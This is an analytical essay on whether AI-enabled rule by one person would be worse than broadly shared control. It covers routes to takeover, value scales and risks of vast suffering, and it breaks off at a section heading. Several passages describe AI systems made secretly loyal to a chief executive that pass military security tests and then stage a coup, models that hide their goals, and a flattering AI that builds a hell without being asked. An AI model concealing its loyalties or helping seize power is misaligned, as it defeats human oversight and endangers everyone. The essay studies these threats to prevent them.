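# Whether the worst futures under a single ruler outweigh the best

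## The choice between one ruler and many, and how to measure it

Extreme power concentration is a possible future in which one person, or a handful of people, decides what happens to humanity and the resources within its reach. People now discuss it because advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might make that kind of control possible for the first time, and might also make it last. Much of the writing on the subject is about how to prevent it, but how bad it would be is a harder question. A ruler whom nobody can stop might build something wonderful that billions of people would never have agreed on, or might fill the world with misery. Comparing such a future with one in which many people share power requires deciding how much the worst results count against the best.

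### What counts as a single ruler

A single ruler is one person, or a small group acting as one, with secure control over the use of most future resources. Stalin does not meet this definition because he ruled only one country, needed other people to carry out his orders, and lost his power when he died. A single ruler need not manage daily affairs and might leave most people alone most of the time, as long as nobody could overrule the ruler on anything the ruler cared about.

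*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a similar standard, that a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. A coup, even in the most powerful country on Earth, would be only a step towards that, because no single institution makes all of those decisions today. No country accounts for more than a quarter of world output, and no company accounts for as much as 1%.

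Broad control is control that a large part of humanity shares, through voting, law, bargaining or divided ownership. If billions of people each owned a share of the available resources and traded with one another, they would have broad control, even if their world did not look like a modern democracy. Today's world is at best a rough example, since almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but the rulers of those countries still have to take each other and everyone else into account.

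Many futures fall between rule by one and rule by many, such as a council of twenty people with different aims who have to strike deals. Others fall outside this choice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could end up with little influence without anyone seizing power, as machines replace people in the economy, government and culture, and institutions lose their reasons to serve human beings. So an argument against a single ruler does not show that control will be widely shared if no such ruler appears.

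### How one person could gain control

Political power has always rested on the cooperation of a great many people, a point that Dean traces to David Hume in *These Parchment Barriers*, the launch essay for the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team. Soldiers and officials have to go along with a government, and taxpayers have to be willing to fund it. If machines can do the fighting and the administration, and data centres generate the revenue, a ruler no longer needs that cooperation.

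Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) turns this worry into three risk factors, all of which assume AI far beyond what existed at the time. One is a workforce of AI systems loyal to the leader of an institution. Suppose an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In some circumstances the robots will then obey an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. Strikes and civil disobedience also lose their force once the ruler can replace the strikers with AI, and the ruler's allies lose influence for the same reason.

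AI systems can also be secretly loyal, and this danger comes mainly from whoever builds them. Forethought describes a chief executive who replaces human staff with obedient AI, then orders it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation makes its successors secretly loyal too. Eventually the military buys systems from this line, which pass its security tests and later carry out a coup. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide their real goals until they can act on them, though these are far short of military systems that could carry out a coup.

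The remaining factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might keep for themselves the systems that are best at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or even billions of copies of a system as efficient as a human brain. If this group tried to seize power, they would not have to defeat a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from stepping in. Exclusive access matters more the further the leading developer is ahead of the rest. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, estimates that the top AI companies' capabilities are within a few months of each other, but she thinks the situation would become extremely precarious if AI began to speed up its own development.

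Power could become concentrated without a coup. 80,000 Hours lists two slower routes. Some people could grow so rich that they can influence or bypass existing institutions, and the public could lose its ability to understand what is going on and to organise in its own interest. Each route makes the other easier, because money buys influence over information and it is easier to take wealth from a confused public.

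Someone who seized one country would control the future only if two more things happened. First, the country would have to dominate all the others, which it could do if it led in AI and development was fast enough. Second, the ruler would have to make the arrangement last. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) sketches how. The ruler trains an AI system to enforce a chosen constitution, gives it command of the police and the military, stores copies in many places, and periodically reloads the original to check that the working copies have not drifted. The reign could continue past a normal human lifespan if the ruler can live indefinitely or leave behind a faithful digital imitation. If the ruler can also design the next generation of subjects to approve of the regime, rebellion need not threaten it and it would have little use for surveillance.

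*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives the most detailed recent estimate, putting the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. It is the LessWrong version of an article that Forethought published in November 2026 under the name of Stefan Torges. Heads of government play a part in over half of that 23%. Two routes contribute the most. In one, an autocratic country pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, and in the other, the leader of a democracy seizes power together with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader are less likely, at about 8% in total, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the threat coming and has the means to stop it.

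These figures rest on the assumptions that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend, so anyone who doubts either should put the overall chance below 23%. They are gut estimates, combined with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Two dozen people with rival aims are not a single ruler in the sense above, because they might have to bargain. Still, at least one person who has worked through the routes in detail thinks the possibility is far from negligible, which is enough to make the comparison worth doing properly.

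### A scale for futures

Let a future with no sentient life, with nobody in it to feel anything, have a value of zero. Let 100 be the amount of happiness in the best feasible future. Count happiness (H) and suffering (S) separately, in units of the same size, where size means intensity multiplied by duration and added up over everyone who feels it. The value of a future is then

V = H − wS

where w is the suffering weight, the number by which one multiplies suffering before subtracting it. Someone who thinks that a unit of suffering matters exactly as much as a unit of happiness sets w at 1.

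Counting happiness and suffering separately lets us see how a future's value changes with w, the weight on suffering, which a single net figure would hide. Suppose a quiet future has 50 units of happiness and no suffering, and a crowded one has 70 of happiness and 20 of suffering. At w = 1, both have a value of 50. At w = 2, the quiet future is still at 50 but the crowded one drops to 30. At w = 4, the crowded future falls to −10, which makes it worse than an empty universe.

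The scale caps happiness at 100 by definition but sets no lower limit for suffering. Whether the worst feasible future lies at −10, −100 or −10,000 depends on what minds can feel and what a ruler could build.

Zero is also not the same as human extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. Even if all life on Earth perished, it gives a chance of around 50% that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. The value of the future after human extinction would therefore depend on whether other civilisations appeared and what they did, and nobody knows what that value would be on average.

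The scale deliberately counts the loss of self-government only through its effect on how people feel. Dean holds that no amount of progress or growth is worth the long-run loss of individual autonomy, and anyone who agrees has a reason to oppose a single ruler even if every subject is blissfully happy. Leaving that reason out is a limitation, but it keeps the question of suffering separate from the question of freedom, and people objecting to dictatorship can easily confuse the two.

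### Averages, spreads and tails

Nobody choosing between one ruler and many knows which future will follow, so the choice is between gambles. The expected value of a gamble is the average value of its possible results, with each weighted by its probability. Variance measures the spread around that average and is calculated by averaging the squared distances from it, using the same weights. The tails are the unlikely results at either end, with the best in the upside tail and the worst in the downside tail.

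Here is an invented example, at equal weighting. Each cell shows happiness minus suffering.

| Result | Probability | Single ruler | Broad control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 10% | 100 − 0 = 100 | 35 − 5 = 30 |
| Middling | 80% | 30 − 5 = 25 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Worst | 10% | 0 − 100 = −100 | 25 − 15 = 10 |
| Average | | 34 − 14 = 20 | 30 − 10 = 20 |

Both gambles have an average of 20, but the variance is 2,100 under the single ruler and 20 under broad control. Most people who look at the table will feel strongly drawn to broad control. Someone who maximises expected value will not act on any such feeling, because they rank gambles by their averages alone, and so they would give up nothing to get one of these gambles instead of the other. The one-in-ten chance of −100 is terrible, but the average already includes it at its full size, and the one-in-ten chance of 100 offsets it exactly.

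This can seem perverse because it usually would be with money. A second million is worth less to a person than the first, so a sensible person prefers one million for certain to a coin-flip between two million and nothing. But the numbers in the table measure value itself, with any such decline already counted, so each point is worth as much as the next. A person who still prefers the narrow gamble either dislikes risk as such or does not accept equal weighting, and these reasons have different consequences.

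The spread in the left-hand column reflects the uncertainty of someone who does not yet know who the ruler will be. Once a particular person has secure control, most of that uncertainty disappears, whether the outcome is good or bad. *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. It lists a global concentration of power among these events.

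### The argument against a single ruler

With the scale in place, the case that the worst futures tip the balance against a single ruler comes down to four premises.

1. Rulers' values vary widely, so handing control to one of them is a gamble over a wide range of futures.
2. The worst outcomes are at least as large as the best.
3. Suffering counts for more than happiness of the same size, so w is above 1.
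4. Sharing power narrows the spread without lowering the average.

The table reflects every assumption here except the extra weight on suffering, and the two options tie. If that weight, w, is 2 instead of 1, the single ruler averages 34 − 28 = 6 and broad control averages 30 − 20 = 10. Any weight above 1 favors broad control, because in this example the single ruler brings more suffering on average (14 units against 10) as well as more happiness.

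All of that depends on numbers chosen to fit the premises, and any of those premises could be false. People who come to rule the world will not be a random sample of humanity. If the routes to power favour one type of person, the spread could be much narrower than the variety of human values suggests. The main reason for concern or optimism would then be the average.

The claim about the worst outcomes covers how bad they are, but not how likely. If the chance of the ruler's worst result falls from 10% to 1%, and the other nine percentage points move to the middling result, the worst future is just as bad. But the ruler's average at equal weighting rises from 20 to about 31, and the average suffering falls to about 5 units, below the 10 under broad control. Increasing the weight on suffering then shifts the comparison further towards the ruler. In this example, most of the suffering under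 broad control comes from the middling case, which is easy to overlook if we focus on the extremes.

Whether w should be above 1 is a question for moral philosophy. Views that give extra weight to suffering range from those that add a modest amount to those that hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering.

The argument depends more than it first appears to on broad control's average, which is 20 in the table only by stipulation. If compromise among billions of people reduced happiness by 10 units in every case, broad control would average 20 − 20 = 0 at w = 2, and the ruler, at 6, would again score higher.

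## How good and how bad the future could be

Suppose a ruler spends 99% of all available resources on making minds as happy as possible and the other 1% on making minds suffer as much as possible, and that we weight happiness and suffering equally. If the same resources can produce as much suffering as happiness, this future has a value of 99 − 1 = 98, which is close to the best feasible value of 100. If they can produce a hundred times as much suffering as happiness, the value is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe. We therefore need to know how bad the worst feasible future is compared with how good the best one is.

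### The energy cost of pleasure and pain

The usual starting point is Carl Shulman's argument in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) that the two extremes should be about the same size. Shulman begins with how little feeling the present world contains compared with what technology might produce. The Sun gives off many orders of magnitude more energy than all life on Earth uses, and nervous systems use only part of what life uses. Digital minds, meaning sentient beings that run on computers, may be impossible, but if they are possible, engineers could copy animal nervous systems using much less energy, then remove everything that doesn't contribute to pleasure or pain.

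Shulman calls matter that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium" and matter that produces the most pain "dolorium". A civilisation that used even a modest share of a galaxy to make either would create so much pleasure or pain that ordinary human and animal lives would barely affect the total.

His default guess is that hedonium and dolorium are equally efficient. A mind presumably needs the same things to feel pleasure as to feel pain, such as memory, a link to decision-making and the ability to reflect. He bases this guess on the lack of any known difference and offers no calculation. If he is right, and the best feasible future turns nearly everything into hedonium, then a ruler who turned everything into dolorium would produce a future worth about −100.

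Human experience seems to point the other way, since most of us can more easily imagine a pain we would do anything to stop than a pleasure of the same strength. Evolution could explain this difference. A deadly injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while a single act of mating adds only a few, so natural selection would tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman accepts that this may be true of animals but thinks it is irrelevant to hedonium and dolorium, because an engineer maximizing pleasure would not need to design for survival and reproduction.

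In the comments on the post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern made a version of the objection that doesn't rely on evolution. Far more arrangements of a body are deadly than healthy, so perhaps painful states of mind are also more numerous than pleasant ones and easier to create. Shulman replied that evolution attached pain to damage, which is easy to detect at a particular spot on the body, and that engineers need not copy that design. Gwern then asked whether the minds have any contact with the outside world. If a mind takes pleasure in the true state of its surroundings, somebody has to make those surroundings good, and an orderly world is harder to build than a ruined one. So Shulman's guess is most plausible for bliss and agony in minds cut off from the outside world. A happy life with real friends and achievements may well be harder to create than a wretched one.

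Magnus Vinding (2022), in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, argues that the pressures that shaped animals might also shape future minds. If those minds have to compete, and severe suffering motivates them better than pleasure does, competition could keep suffering more intense than pleasure. This is more of a worry with many rivals than under a secure ruler, who has nobody to outcompete. But a vindictive ruler may want to make particular enemies suffer, or at least convincing copies of them, rather than create dolorium. Those minds would still have whatever imbalance between suffering and pleasure evolution gave them.

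A more basic problem is that nobody has said what the units are. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman, imagines someone asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. We could not say how many units of each a joule would produce, because we don't know what counts as one unit. Philosophers have proposed counting just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a feeling that someone can detect. But it is unclear what that would mean for a fish, let alone for a machine that nobody has built. And a machine that felt as many of these differences as possible might not strike us as suffering especially badly.

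Knutsson adds that energy efficiency differs from intensity. The most efficient way to produce pleasure might be to create a huge number of faintly pleased minds, so hedonium and dolorium could be equally efficient even if agony can be far more intense than bliss. Shulman's comparison also leaves out the resources needed to design and build the hardware, and machines for producing pain might be easier to invent.

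Some philosophers think a single scale makes sense. Ole Martin Moen argues in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary. If so, we can subtract one from the other, but the dimension could still extend further on one side. Temperature, also a single dimension, has a lowest possible value but no comparable upper limit.

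There is also an old view, which Vinding takes seriously, that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. On this view, happiness is zero in every possible future, and the best future is merely painless. There would be no upside tail, because a ruler could only do harm or avoid it.

It seems to me a sensible but weak default to assume that equal amounts of good and bad take equal resources to produce. We know of no reason to expect any other particular ratio, but this one could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

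### How intense human experience gets

Studying people can suggest whether the range of feeling is narrow or wide, though it can't tell us what engineered minds might feel. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) argue that the strongest human feelings are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. Questionnaires can give the impression that the ratio is at most ten, because they usually ask people to rate pleasure or pain from 0 to 10.

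In a 2019 pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 97 adults aged 21 to 64 recalled their two most intense pleasures and said how many times more intense the most intense one was than the other. They did the same for pains. Another 13 responses were discarded as likely bots. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. Among the 77 clearest responses on each question, at least three quarters gave a ratio of 1.5 or more.

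If the top step alone doubles intensity, the whole range can be very wide with only a few such steps. Six doublings multiply intensity by 64, and seven by 128. The respondents also rated the same experiences on a slider from 0 to 10, and more than 85% of them had directly stated a ratio larger than the one between their two scores. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect that people use most of the scale in the ordinary way but fit an enormous range of feeling into the last point or two.

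Justin Schmidt, who created a pain scale for insect stings by letting the insects sting him, said that one harvester ant sting was equivalent to ten honeybee stings, and one bullet ant sting to ten harvester ant stings. On pleasure, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) quote Bertrand Russell in *No Easy Eutopia*, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt that he would have done it.

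The survey was small and relied on people's memories and their ability to put numbers to feelings, and some may have exaggerated. Its main limitation for comparing the two extremes is that the ratios compare pleasures only with pleasures and pains only with pains. A median ratio of 2 between the top two experiences on each side does not show that the best pleasures match the worst pains, because one side could still be much more intense than the other. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy leave that question to a larger survey.

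Even a larger survey would cover only feelings that people have had. Shulman thinks that someone who had experienced both extremes would be less inclined to treat pain as stronger, because people today have experienced so little intense pleasure. Vinding points out that most of us have not experienced anything close to the worst suffering either.

Another objection comes from the Weber-Fechner law, which relates the strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels. Ernst Weber found that people notice a change only when the stimulus grows by a roughly constant fraction. If you can barely tell 100 grams from 105, you will need about 210 grams to notice a difference from 200. Gustav Fechner concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation. If pain works this way, far worse injuries might hurt only somewhat more,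 and the range of human feeling could be narrow.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that the limit may be on what we notice rather than what we feel. Someone in agony might be unable to tell whether the pain has grown by 3% and still suffer from the increase. That is possible, but another part of their case relies on what people notice. To show that a wide range of feeling is more than a choice of units, they imagine increasing a person's pain very gradually and counting every difference the person notices. If a pain has to grow by 5% before anyone notices, a tenfold increase takes about 47 steps and a hundredfold increase about 94. Measured in steps, the hundredfold increase is only twice as large as the tenfold one. This is Knutsson's problem again, and we can't learn which measure to use by asking people for ratios.

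### How one flaw can lose most of the value

The best future would need more than intense happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that near-best futures, which they define as those achieving at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, are a much narrower target than they seem. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half of that value.

"No Easy Eutopia" describes a future called common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Nature has recovered, bargaining has replaced war, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Most people would accept this future at once, but it might achieve almost none of the value that is possible. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, even an ideal society across the whole Milky Way would achieve only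 about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

A very large civilisation could still fall short of the best future. It might treat digital minds as property, or ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural. It might produce simple bliss on a vast scale when what matters is friendship and understanding, or make the opposite mistake. Its inhabitants might be perfectly content and never realise what they had missed.

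Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be more like a product of several factors than a sum. In a sum, a very low score on one factor removes only that factor's share, but in a product it makes the total low even if every other score is high. A footnote in *No Easy Eutopia* gives six scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

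The essay also has a toy model in which a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value of a future is about 0.03. A future that beats three quarters of the alternatives scores 0.034, while one that beats 99.9% of them scores 0.48. So a future in the top quarter could have only about 7% of the value of a one-in-a-thousand future.

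The total happiness under a ruler is the product of four factors: the share of reachable resources the ruler uses, the share of those that goes to happy minds, how much happiness the minds get from each unit of resources compared with the maximum, and the share of the available time it all lasts. A ruler who scores 0.9 on each factor reaches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66, or 66 on the scale. A ruler who scores 1 on three factors but spends 95% of the resources on monuments to himself, leaving 5% for happy minds, reaches only 5.

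The model probably underestimates a single ruler's chance of success because it treats the factors as independent. One person would make all of these decisions, and someone careful enough to get the first three right is more likely to get the fourth right too. For the same reason, a careless ruler is more likely to get everything wrong.

### Whether the worst futures are as narrow a target

None of the factors in this model can fall below zero, so a flaw can at worst leave the universe empty or mediocre. To model a future full of suffering, we have to replace the happy minds with suffering ones. The same four factors then determine how bad it is. If the worst possible future scores −100, a sadistic ruler who spends a twentieth of all resources on torment, with perfect efficiency and for all the available time, produces a future that scores −5. Getting near −100 would take the same single-minded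 effort as getting near 100.

In that sense the worst futures are as narrow a target as the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the vast majority of possible uses of resources have essentially no value, which suggests that most futures are close to zero compared with either extreme. A commenter on Shulman's post expected competition to keep futures near zero, because groups that used their resources for bliss or torment would lose out to groups that used them for growth. A secure ruler faces no such competition and could go to either extreme.

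We cannot tell whether an extremely good or an extremely bad future is more likely just from how small a share of possible futures each makes up, because that share matters less if somebody is trying to bring such a future about. Many people would like to create a wonderful future, and few want the most suffering possible for its own sake, though how often rulers are cruel is a separate question.

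The symmetry also depends on counting only happiness and suffering. If a near-best future also needs freedom, knowledge, friendship and variety, then a future that lacks any one of them falls short, while agony alone is enough to make a future terrible. Someone who values many things should therefore expect the best futures to be harder to reach than the worst.

The best and worst futures can also differ in size because of how value adds up. Many people feel that another galaxy of happy people adds very little after the first few billion, but far fewer would say the same about galaxies of torture. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that it seems possible to make any dystopia twice as bad by making it larger or its suffering more severe. They also point out that a lower limit on value would have an odd consequence. In a world close to the limit, it would be worth adding any amount of further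 suffering to gain a small amount of good.

If value has a ceiling but no floor, the worst future can be far worse than the best is good. For this case, Moorhouse and MacAskill use illustrative values of 1 for the best feasible future, 0.8 for common-sense utopia and −10,000 for the worst feasible future. On a view with no limits in either direction, they put the worst at −1. The size of the downside can therefore depend on a moral judgement about whether value has limits, even if hedonium and dolorium take exactly the same resources to produce. That judgement is closely related to whether suffering deserves extra weight.

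On views like this, slightly flawed futures can also fail to be mostly great. Suppose we count good and bad things separately, each additional unit of either matters less than the one before, and common-sense utopia is good enough to be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that a civilisation that fills every reachable star would then not be mostly great if it contained one star system's worth of bad things in total, even if everything else in it went perfectly.

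### How much of the suffering lies in the worst cases

An extremely bad future can still add little to expected suffering if it is unlikely enough. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Tobias Baumann asks whether the worst futures account for most expected suffering. He suggests we might say they do if the worst 1% of futures contain more than half of it, or if the worst 5% contain more than 80%, though he admits these thresholds are arbitrary.

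He also uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is 0 if everybody has the same income and approaches 1 if one person has all of it. Applied to futures, it is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering and close to 1 if nearly all of the suffering lies in a tiny fraction of them. If L(p) is the share of expected suffering in the worst fraction p of futures, then

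G = 2 ∫ L(p) dp − 1

with p running from 0 to 1. If suffering is the same everywhere, the worst tenth of futures contains a tenth of it, the worst half contains half, and so on. The integral is then ½ and G is 0.

In the invented gambles from earlier, the worst tenth of futures under the single ruler contained 10 of the 14 units of expected suffering, and the Gini coefficient was 0.64. Under broad control, where suffering ranged only from 5 to 15, the coefficient was 0.09. For comparison, Baumann cites estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 for global income and suggests 0.75 as a threshold for saying that extreme outcomes dominate.

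What we should expect in reality depends on the shape of the distribution. Baumann thinks a lognormal distribution is plausible for future suffering, because it arises when many independent factors multiply together, much as in the model of value above. Its spread depends on sigma (σ), the standard deviation of the logarithm of suffering. In a Pareto distribution, which researchers often use for the death tolls of wars, a future with ten times as much suffering is 10ᵃ times rarer, where a is the Pareto index. A lower index means a heavier tail and a higher Gini coefficient, which equals 1/(2a − 1).

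The Gini coefficients below come from Baumann's figures and formula. The shares in the last column are additional calculations for the same distributions.

| Distribution of suffering | Gini coefficient | Share in the worst 1% of futures |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.52 | 9% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 0.84 | 37% |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 0.33 | 10% |
| Pareto, a = 1.2 | 0.71 | 46% |
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | 0.83 | 66% |

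A high Gini coefficient does not guarantee that the very worst futures contain most of the suffering. The lognormal distribution with a sigma of 2 has a Gini coefficient well above Baumann's threshold of 0.75, but the worst 1% of futures contain much less than half of the suffering. The Pareto distribution with an index of 1.2 has a lower Gini coefficient, but the worst 1% contain a larger share of the suffering.

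If suffering follows a lognormal distribution, the worst 1% of futures contain more than half of it only when sigma is above about 2.3. Roughly one future in six would then contain more than ten times as much suffering as the median future. Five independent factors could produce that much spread if each typically raised or lowered suffering by a factor of three. If each typically changed it by only a factor of two, sigma would be about 1.5 and the worst 1% would contain a little over a fifth of the suffering. In a Pareto distribution, the worst 1% contain more than half of the suffering only when the index is below about 1.18, so futures with at least ten times as much suffering can be at most about fifteen times rarer.

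Nobody can measure these numbers for the long-term future, so Baumann looks at other kinds of harm. The death tolls of wars and the damage from natural disasters both have heavy tails, which somewhat supports concentrating on the worst cases. It is less clear whether the few worst crimes do more total harm than the many lesser ones. The suffering people cause today also seems to have several large sources. Factory farming is an obvious candidate for the largest, but industrial fishing, insect farming and accidental harm to animals might rival it.

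One reason to expect heavier tails in the future is that most futures probably contain almost no suffering compared with what is physically possible, so the worst could be many orders of magnitude worse. Baumann is not convinced that this makes the future special, since the death tolls of wars also span many orders of magnitude. He also warns that uncertainty about the size of the universe can make the distribution look extremely unequal without helping us decide what to do. He prefers to compare how much suffering we should expect from different states of the world, such as which values have the most power and how far different groups cooperate. On that basis he finds only moderate support for the idea that worst cases dominate, and recommends giving them a significant share of our efforts, but not all.

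His analysis covers the future as a whole, so it does not show that a single ruler would make the tail heavier. The same mathematics applies to happiness. If both tails are heavy, a few extremely good futures could account for most expected happiness, just as a few terrible ones account for most expected suffering. The comparison would then depend largely on how likely a ruler is to bring about each extreme.

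## How one ruler could cause suffering on a vast scale

An s-risk (suffering risk) is a risk of suffering far greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. A single ruler could cause suffering on that scale deliberately or by accident. It could happen through cruelty, ideological punishment, the exploitation of digital minds, bad instructions to a powerful AI, or the permanent oppression of a living population. These routes need different technology and can fail at different points.

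### Suffering as a goal and as a side effect

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by their cause. Agential s-risks come from powerful beings who intend harm, while incidental ones are unintended results of pursuing some other large goal. Natural s-risks arise without anyone's intervention, though a secure ruler who could end such suffering but doesn't is choosing to let it continue.

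Mao's Great Leap Forward starved about 30 million people. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), calls it the greatest of Mao's atrocities. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus and his co-authors, excludes accidental famines from its count of atrocities because accidents reveal little about what the people in charge wanted. Whether a ruler intends the suffering matters for predicting the future, because better technology might reduce starvation from failed plans but makes things worse when the ruler wants people to suffer.

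Althaus and his co-authors expect intended harm to become the main source of future harm, since technology has already greatly reduced deaths from infection and hunger. But technology mostly removes the side effects that powerful people want to avoid. Modern technology also makes it possible for factory farming to kill hundreds of billions of animals a year, which their essay calls arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time. A capable ruler would probably remove only the side effects that bothered them.

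Suffering that is only a side effect is easier to prevent, at least in principle. A ruler who only wants the product would accept a painless way of making it if the cost were about the same. If there were several powers in the world, the others could pay an indifferent one to use a slightly more expensive method. A single ruler already controls everything that anyone could offer, so no one else would have anything to bargain with.

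### Cruelty and revenge

Some dictators have enjoyed hurting people. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe how Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he watched the film of their deaths repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann link such behaviour to malevolent traits, meaning strong narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism or sadism.

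Past dictators could make a victim suffer only until the victim died. Mind uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as a digital mind, would remove that limit if it is possible. A ruler could keep an uploaded victim alive for as long as the computers ran, and could make copies. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with this technology and an AI that obeys them. In their scenario, the dictator would also be immortal, and there would be no disobedient guards, plotting officers or foreign armies left to restrain any sadism.

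Cruelty might still fail to produce suffering on the largest scale, because a sadist who enjoys watching can only watch so much. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that selfish desires generally need fewer resources than moral ones, and that most egoists would be satisfied with a galaxy or two. Revenge has a similar limit. A thousand enemies copied a thousand times each make a million victims, which is horrific but far fewer than the energy of one star could support. The ruler might even be satisfied with software that imitates suffering without feeling it. Some people with cruel urges would rather not have them, and a ruler who felt this way could use advanced technology to remove those urges.

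None of these limits applies to a ruler who wants as much real suffering as possible, whether or not anyone is watching. Some dictators have enjoyed torture, which shows that powerful people can be sadistic, but this is much weaker evidence that a ruler would want to fill galaxies with suffering.

### Punishment that an ideology demands

A fanatic may torture people without enjoying it. Althaus and his co-authors define ideological fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. They attribute 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors, but admit that many of their classifications are debatable.

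Most people are at least partly retributivist, meaning they think the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself. They usually want to punish only a few serious wrongdoers, and not forever. Fanaticism can remove both limits, so that everyone who disagrees with the fanatic's ideology seems to deserve punishment and endless punishment seems just.

Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about eternal punishment and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They asked whether, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Respondents counted as consistent supporters if they agreed, chose "forever" when asked separately how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of all people deserve this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan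 met all three conditions, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. China's high figure suggests that the attitude does not depend on religion, since most Chinese respondents were atheists or agnostics.

These numbers are disturbing but hard to interpret. Nearly two thirds of the original sample dropped out of the analysis, many of the rest gave inconsistent answers, and paid online respondents often click through questions quickly. Agreeing with an abstract statement also has no consequences. Support for creating hell had a correlation of 0.25 with sadism, and somewhat stronger correlations with several measures of fanaticism, so the answers were probably not pure noise. They show that the idea appeals to some ordinary people, but not how many would carry it out.

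A religious ruler might use much the same technology as a cruel one to make scripture literally true, or a flattering AI might do so without being asked. Suppose the ruler expects to find paradise and to see the damned suffering from there, as Thomas Aquinas described. An AI whose goal was to make the ruler's experience match those expectations might build both paradise and hell.

Religious doctrine gives believers, but not secular fanatics, reasons not to create a hell themselves. Christianity and Islam reserve judgement for God, and most believers would regard a man-made hell as blasphemy. Many Christians also believe that God will eventually save everyone, or that the damned cease to exist.

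Fanatics normally face practical obstacles too. They struggle to form coalitions with people they despise, and their dogmas make them worse at science. Nazi Germany rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics" and drove out many of the people who understood them. Other countries could also go to war to stop the fanatics. A secure ruler no longer needs coalitions or has to fear foreign armies, and capable AI could do the science.

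Designing AI to serve the wishes a person would have after careful reflection might not protect against a fanatical ruler. Some proposals take this approach because such a ruler might change course after learning more. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* imagines a case in 2040 in which the leader of a theocracy, who has overseen thousands of executions, obtains a superintelligent AI. To change his mind, he would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. He might much prefer that the AI reshape the world to fit his beliefs, and an AI that served his deepest wishes might do so.

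This is a serious worry about someone who has already killed for a creed, but zeal can fade. Caplan observes that founders of totalitarian movements are usually sincere, but over time the leadership comes to care more about keeping control than remaking human nature. The danger is greatest if the ruler makes the punishments irreversible while still a true believer.

Fanaticism may also be too broad an explanation. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a scholar from Indonesia pointed to the country's massacres of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers. A coauthor of the essay replied that fanatical anti-communism largely drove those killings. But if every cause used to justify mass killing counts as fanatical, counterexamples are hard to find. This objection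 doesn't apply to a commenter's narrower claim in the essay's LessWrong discussion that someone who only wants to conquer has no reason to make anyone suffer forever.

### How such a person could come to control AI

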